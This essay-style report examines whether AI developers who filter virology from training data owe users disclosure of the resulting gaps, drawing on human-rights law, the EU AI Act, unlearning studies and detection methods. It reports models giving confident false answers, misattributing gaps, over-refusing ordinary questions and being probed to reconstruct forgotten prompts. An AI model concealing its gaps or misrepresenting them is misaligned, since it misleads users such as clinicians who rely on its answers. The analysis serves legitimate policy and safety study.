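Two European cases are relevant to imprecise filters. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 after a Turkish court blocked all of Google's website-hosting service because one site allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk. The block also cut off a student's unrelated academic site. In *Scarlet v. SABAM* (2011), the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music,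 partly because the filter might fail to distinguish lawful from unlawful material. A government that ordered a virology filter would have to answer the same objection, though it could claim a far weightier purpose than copyright.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Article 11 protects the right to receive and impart information. Article 13 says scientific research shall be free of constraint, a guarantee the text of the US Constitution doesn't contain. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven a university out of Budapest, and held that academic freedom covers distributing knowledge as well as doing research. Scientists could argue that a compulsory filter hinders both. However, Article 52 allows lawmakers to limit either right if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of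 the right. A filter that leaves every paper in print would probably respect that essence, but it would still have to be proportionate.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom indispensable for research. Both sides of the dispute can draw on it, since a filter may deny a doctor some of those benefits but an epidemic would deny people much more. The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant wants restrictions on science to be proportionate, with states choosing the least restrictive measure that would work. The United States has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

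International law on expression is closer to the European model. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across frontiers, but allows restrictions necessary for purposes such as national security and public health. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) considers how this right applies to AI output, which earlier scholars had discussed mainly under the First Amendment.

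None of these treaties prevents a company from choosing to filter, though some might require a state to act if private decisions left people with no real access to information. No court is known to have applied any of them to removing training data.

### What the EU code asks of developers

Among democracies, the European Union has come closest to officially requesting filtering. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission said in a statement quoted by ASIS International that these risks include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A group of experts that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work on its safety and security chapter.

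BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary of the code, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the measures that may be appropriate, along with changing a model's behaviour and giving people access in stages. ALLAI (2025) explains that companies that sign the code must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and reduce any unacceptable risk before they go further. They don't have to use filtering if other measures reduce the risk enough.

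The code is also voluntary, as CSET points out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act and show regulators that its own methods are adequate.

The AI Act could make this option mandatory. If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a model's systemic risk, it can request the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. If an open-weight model had dangerous knowledge of virology, the Commission might conclude that only a version trained without that knowledge could go on the market. The provider could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would have to decide how far Articles 11 and 13 of the Charter protect what a model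 learns.

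## What users are owed when a model has undisclosed gaps

A developer may be free to filter its training data and still owe users an account of what it removed. If a model refuses a question, users know to look elsewhere, but nothing alerts them to a knowledge gap, so they may mistake whatever the model produces for an ordinary answer.

### A clinician asks about a virus family

Suppose a broad filter removed nearly everything about hantaviruses, which people usually catch from rodents. A doctor in a rural hospital is treating a farm worker with a fever and a falling platelet count. She suspects a hantavirus and asks a model whether she needs to isolate him.

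Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to isolate a patient with hantavirus. If the model refuses to answer, she loses a few minutes phoning a reference laboratory. A model with an undisclosed gap might instead give her a wrong answer confidently. Most hantaviruses don't spread between people, but Andes virus, found in South America, sometimes does. A model that had learned the general rule but lacked the papers on the exception could tell her that isolation is unnecessary. Or it might recommend fluids, monitoring and specialist advice, which is sensible for almost any severe infection but doesn't answer her question.

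If she hadn't thought of hantaviruses, she would ask what could be causing the illness. The model might then list dengue, leptospirosis and sepsis but omit hantaviruses. She can check a claim, and she may look elsewhere if an answer is vague, but she can't tell from a plausible list that an item is missing.

A narrow filter aimed at methods of altering viruses would leave clinical guidance in the data. A doctor using the model has no way of knowing whether the developer used a narrow filter or a broader one.

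### Trusting a source for good reasons

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs by their own judgement. Elizabeth Fricker's *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006) considers an ideal knower who accepts only what she has found out for herself, and argues that no human being could live that way. People depend on others for most of what they know. Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) argues that people can rely on someone else's judgement and remain autonomous if they have their own reasons for thinking it is likely to be correct and weigh it against contrary evidence. To do that, they need some idea of where the source is weak.

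The argument against hidden removal starts with the doctor's trust in the model. She trusts it about hantaviruses because it has answered her questions about other infections well. That is a good reason only if its reliability carries over to hantaviruses. The developer knows that it doesn't and hasn't told her, so she trusts the model where she wouldn't if she knew.

Someone can accept this objection to concealment and still accept the filter. If the developer announces the gap, the doctor has less information than she would like, but she can decide where to get the rest.

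Developers can reply that every source has unknown gaps. No encyclopedia lists all the articles it lacks, and a teacher can't warn students about what she never learned. Users also know that models make mistakes, since most chatbots carry a notice saying so. A doctor who relies only on a chatbot to decide whether to isolate a patient is careless whether or not the model has undisclosed gaps.

No developer can owe users a complete list of what a model doesn't know, but a general warning doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Users can learn from experience where ordinary gaps fall, because models tend to know less about obscure or recent subjects. A hazard filter breaks this pattern by removing knowledge of dangerous viruses, even well-studied ones, while leaving the model excellent on the common cold. Developers can't disclose gaps they don't know about, but they chose this one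 and can easily describe it, so they should tell users about it.

### How models answer about what they never learned

If filtered models reliably admitted ignorance, hidden removal would matter much less. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that they do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a mathematical model of a language model that has memorised every fact in its training data and has to respond to questions about facts that weren't there. The language model says "I don't know" as often as is typical for that kind of question, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. If α is the share of cases in which it gives an answer, and n is the number of possible answers, then:

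probability of a wrong answer = α × (n − 1) / n

With invented figures of α = 0.9 and n = 10:

0.9 × 9/10 = 81%

The language model would guess correctly 9% of the time and admit ignorance 10% of the time. Real models can use related knowledge to do better than random guessing, and developers can train them to abstain more often. But people who publish on a virus rarely write "I don't know", so a model trained on such text gets little practice at admitting ignorance, and filtering out the facts doesn't give it any more.

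Direct evidence is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice and completion tests on models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so their results don't show what a filtered chatbot would tell a doctor.

Rathi and Radford came closest to testing this. They taught their largest medicine-filtered models to chat, asked them commonly searched health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Models trained with individual medical tokens removed answered correctly far less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford report the drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Filtering whole documents had a milder effect. On a set of general instructions, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

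Many of the bad answers were easy to spot. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others were mostly coherent but completely false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease, which a worried reader could believe. Rathi and Radford did not report how many answers were of each kind, so their results don't show how often the errors were convincing. Their models were also small. A larger model produces more fluent text, which could make more of its errors convincing, though it might also be better at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

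Research on unlearning adds some evidence, mostly from efforts to remove private information. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off. Harsh methods damage neighbouring knowledge. In a test using fictional authors, one such method cut a model's accuracy from 70% to 23% on authors it was supposed to remember. Gentler methods steer the model towards substitute answers and preserve its other knowledge, but the model may then make things up, such as calling Einstein a dancer after being trained to stop calling him a physicist.

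Tan and colleagues also criticise a standard measure of success, which gives an unlearned model a high score if it behaves like a model retrained without the data. They argue that a refusal, a minimal reply or even silence is often better. Their criticism applies to hazard filtering because a filtered model is a model trained without the data. It would score close to ideal on that measure even if it gave the doctor false information about Andes virus.

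An unlearning method called *BLADE* (2026) sometimes makes a model produce meaningless strings when asked about a removed subject. The paper argues that this is safer than a plausible wrong answer, which can mislead users, because gibberish at least shows them that the knowledge is absent. It adds that developers could easily replace the gibberish with a standard "I don't know".

### Whether outsiders can detect missing science

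If developers don't disclose gaps, outsiders might find them by testing. Noels and colleagues have the most developed method for measuring silent omission, though they applied it to politics. They used 156,486 answers that 14 models gave when asked, in up to six languages, "Tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures.

Another language model first compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. It marked 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8%, or roughly 13,800, as hallucinations because they described somebody else. The researchers excluded both groups from the search for omissions. A language model then checked the remaining answers for praise or accusations under three headings: international crimes, human rights and the United Nations' development goals. Because no authoritative list exists of what an answer about a politician should include, the researchers relied on agreement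 among the models. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer mentioned a point, leaving it out counted as an omission. By this measure, GPT-4o failed to mention a widely reported crime for 9% of 310 figures from one group of developed countries.

The researchers did not adjust for length, and some of the models with the most omissions also wrote the shortest answers. Agreement was sometimes rare too, existing for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

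The same method could find a gap in one model's virology if the other models had no such gap. It would fail if several developers filtered the same material. With 14 valid answers, a point needs 12 mentions to reach 80%. If three models lack a fact, at most 11 can mention it:

11 / 14 ≈ 79%

The fact then no longer counts as something a model should mention, so the test records no omission for any model. Specialised results might never reach 80% in the first place. The method also discards hallucinations, so a filtered model that invented an answer about hantaviruses would drop out of the count just when it was most misleading.

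Virologists could adapt the test by writing the list of expected points themselves and counting invented answers as failures. They would also need comparison subjects. If a model did poorly on hantaviruses but well on equally well-documented viruses that nobody considers dangerous, deliberate removal would be a likely explanation. In their study of DeepSeek R1, Qiu and colleagues included 20 topics unrelated to China for comparison and found no censorship on them.

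Their main technique was to check R1's answers against its written reasoning, partly by giving that reasoning to a second DeepSeek model and comparing the two models' answers. This can't be transferred to a filtered model because it depends on the model having learned the information. In a filtered model, the information would be missing from the reasoning as well as the answers.

Comparing a model with an unaltered version of itself would reveal more, but the differences can still be faint. In an unlearning test, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to compare two models and describe how their answers differed. One model left answers incomplete or generic more often, but both invented facts. Two of the descriptions scored 0.64 and 0.59 for telling the models' answers apart, where 0.5 is chance.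 A doctor who sees a single answer could not notice such a difference.

### What developers disclose, and what the law requires

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found no leading developer that gave precise details of its filtering, and public documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic suggest this was still true in October 2026. OpenAI has said the most, but has not disclosed what its hazard filters catch or what share of the data they removed.

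Disclosure across the industry is also poor. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

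Two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In it, developers report the types of data, their approximate size, the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, along with what they did to respect copyright and remove illegal content. But papers on virology are legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning that it removed them. For example, nobody could tell from Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 whether the model had learned about hantaviruses.

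California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring developers to disclose such gaps. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and for what purpose. A developer that removed virology data would apparently have to report a modification. But "we filtered the data for safety" might satisfy the requirement, and the doctor could not tell from that statement whether the model lacked information about hantaviruses.

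xAI is challenging even this much disclosure in its lawsuit against AB 2013, on grounds of trade secrecy as well as free speech. The company argues that its choice of datasets is commercially valuable and that the state can't force it to reveal it. The trade-secret argument has some force against requiring a detailed list of sources, which a rival could copy, but much less against requiring a statement that a model lacks most research on certain viruses, which would hardly help a rival build a better product.

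American courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products than of laws that make them express opinions. A disclosure rule would therefore be more likely to survive a free speech challenge if it required statements like "We removed most papers on these virus families" rather than "We removed dangerous content," which includes a judgement.

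### Telling users without guiding misusers

A complete list of removals could lead misusers to the most dangerous papers, as Bostrom's idea of attention hazards suggests. The danger depends on how precise the filter is. A broad filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* removes tens of millions of documents, most of them probably harmless, so the list would be a poor guide to the dangerous ones. A precise filter would produce a shorter list with a much higher share of hazardous papers, so there is a stronger case for keeping that list secret. Publishing the filter's score for each document would be even more dangerous, because a misuser could sort by it.

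However, secrecy may not hide the boundaries of a gap. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes using an unlearned model to reconstruct some of the questions its developer had wanted it to forget. Some reconstructions matched no forgotten question, and the removed subjects included individual people, so the method may work less well on a filtered field of science. Still, a determined outsider could learn something about a gap by questioning the model, which the doctor has no time to do.

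Developers could instead disclose the categories of material they removed. They might state that they excluded most technical research on how certain virus families infect people but kept clinical and public health guidance, and give the approximate share of each field removed. A misuser would learn almost nothing new from this notice, because governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens. The doctor could use it to see which subjects to check elsewhere, if she read it. Most users never open a model's documentation, so category disclosure works best for hospitals and laboratories that choose a model on behalf of many people.

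A statement from the model itself would reach users when they need it. To test whether a filtered model could be trained to identify questions about the subject it was missing, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. This is a problem for hazard filtering because the best-documented hazard filters also remove whole documents.

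Even the better models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, though they could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model. A notice based on this ability could warn users that the model has little medical knowledge, but not specify which areas are missing. This vagueness limits what someone trying to misuse the model can learn, but it would also make the doctor distrust good answers.

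The wording of such statements also matters. *R-TOFU* (2025) used GPT-4o to write examples of reasoning in which a model tries to answer, finds that it lacks the knowledge and stops without guessing. Developers can use such examples to teach a model to express doubt, but the doubt it expresses may not match what it actually lacks. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reports that unlearned models most often attribute a gap to their training data. That explanation is misleading, because the data did include the subject and the developer removed the knowledge afterwards. For a model trained on filtered data, it would be true but incomplete, because the user would still not know that the omission was deliberate.

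A statement of this kind doesn't help with the doctor's other question, about what could be causing the illness. She doesn't mention hantaviruses, so her question wouldn't trigger a notice about them. Only a standing warning, or clinical guidance kept in the training data, would protect her.

Users also can't tell whether a developer's notice is accurate, a weakness that a confidential audit addresses. Ball and Hackemann point out that the AI Act already obliges developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this obligation. The required documentation expressly includes cleaning and filtering methods, but the Act exempts makers of open-weight models below its systemic-risk threshold.

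Inspecting a filter can reveal faults that its makers have not mentioned. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. Removals correlated closely with blocklisted words. The filters removed mentions of marginalised groups disproportionately often but frequently missed private information and explicit hate speech. An auditor could run the same kind of test on sentences from hospital guidelines and gene therapy papers without publishing anything that would help someone misuse the science.

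But the doctor learns nothing from an audit that stays confidential. Such an audit also requires trust in the auditor, and Ball and Hackemann warn that the state itself may want information suppressed. Its best use is therefore to verify a public notice. The developer would state which categories it removed and roughly how much of each. An auditor with access to the full list would then confirm that the statement is true and that the filter removed nothing else on a large scale.

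Users are owed at least the category notice, since it takes little effort to provide, gives misusers almost no help and lets people decide when to look elsewhere. Developers who sell models for medicine or research owe more, because their customers will act on the answers. They should test what the model says about the subjects they removed, and fix any errors it states confidently before a doctor relies on one.
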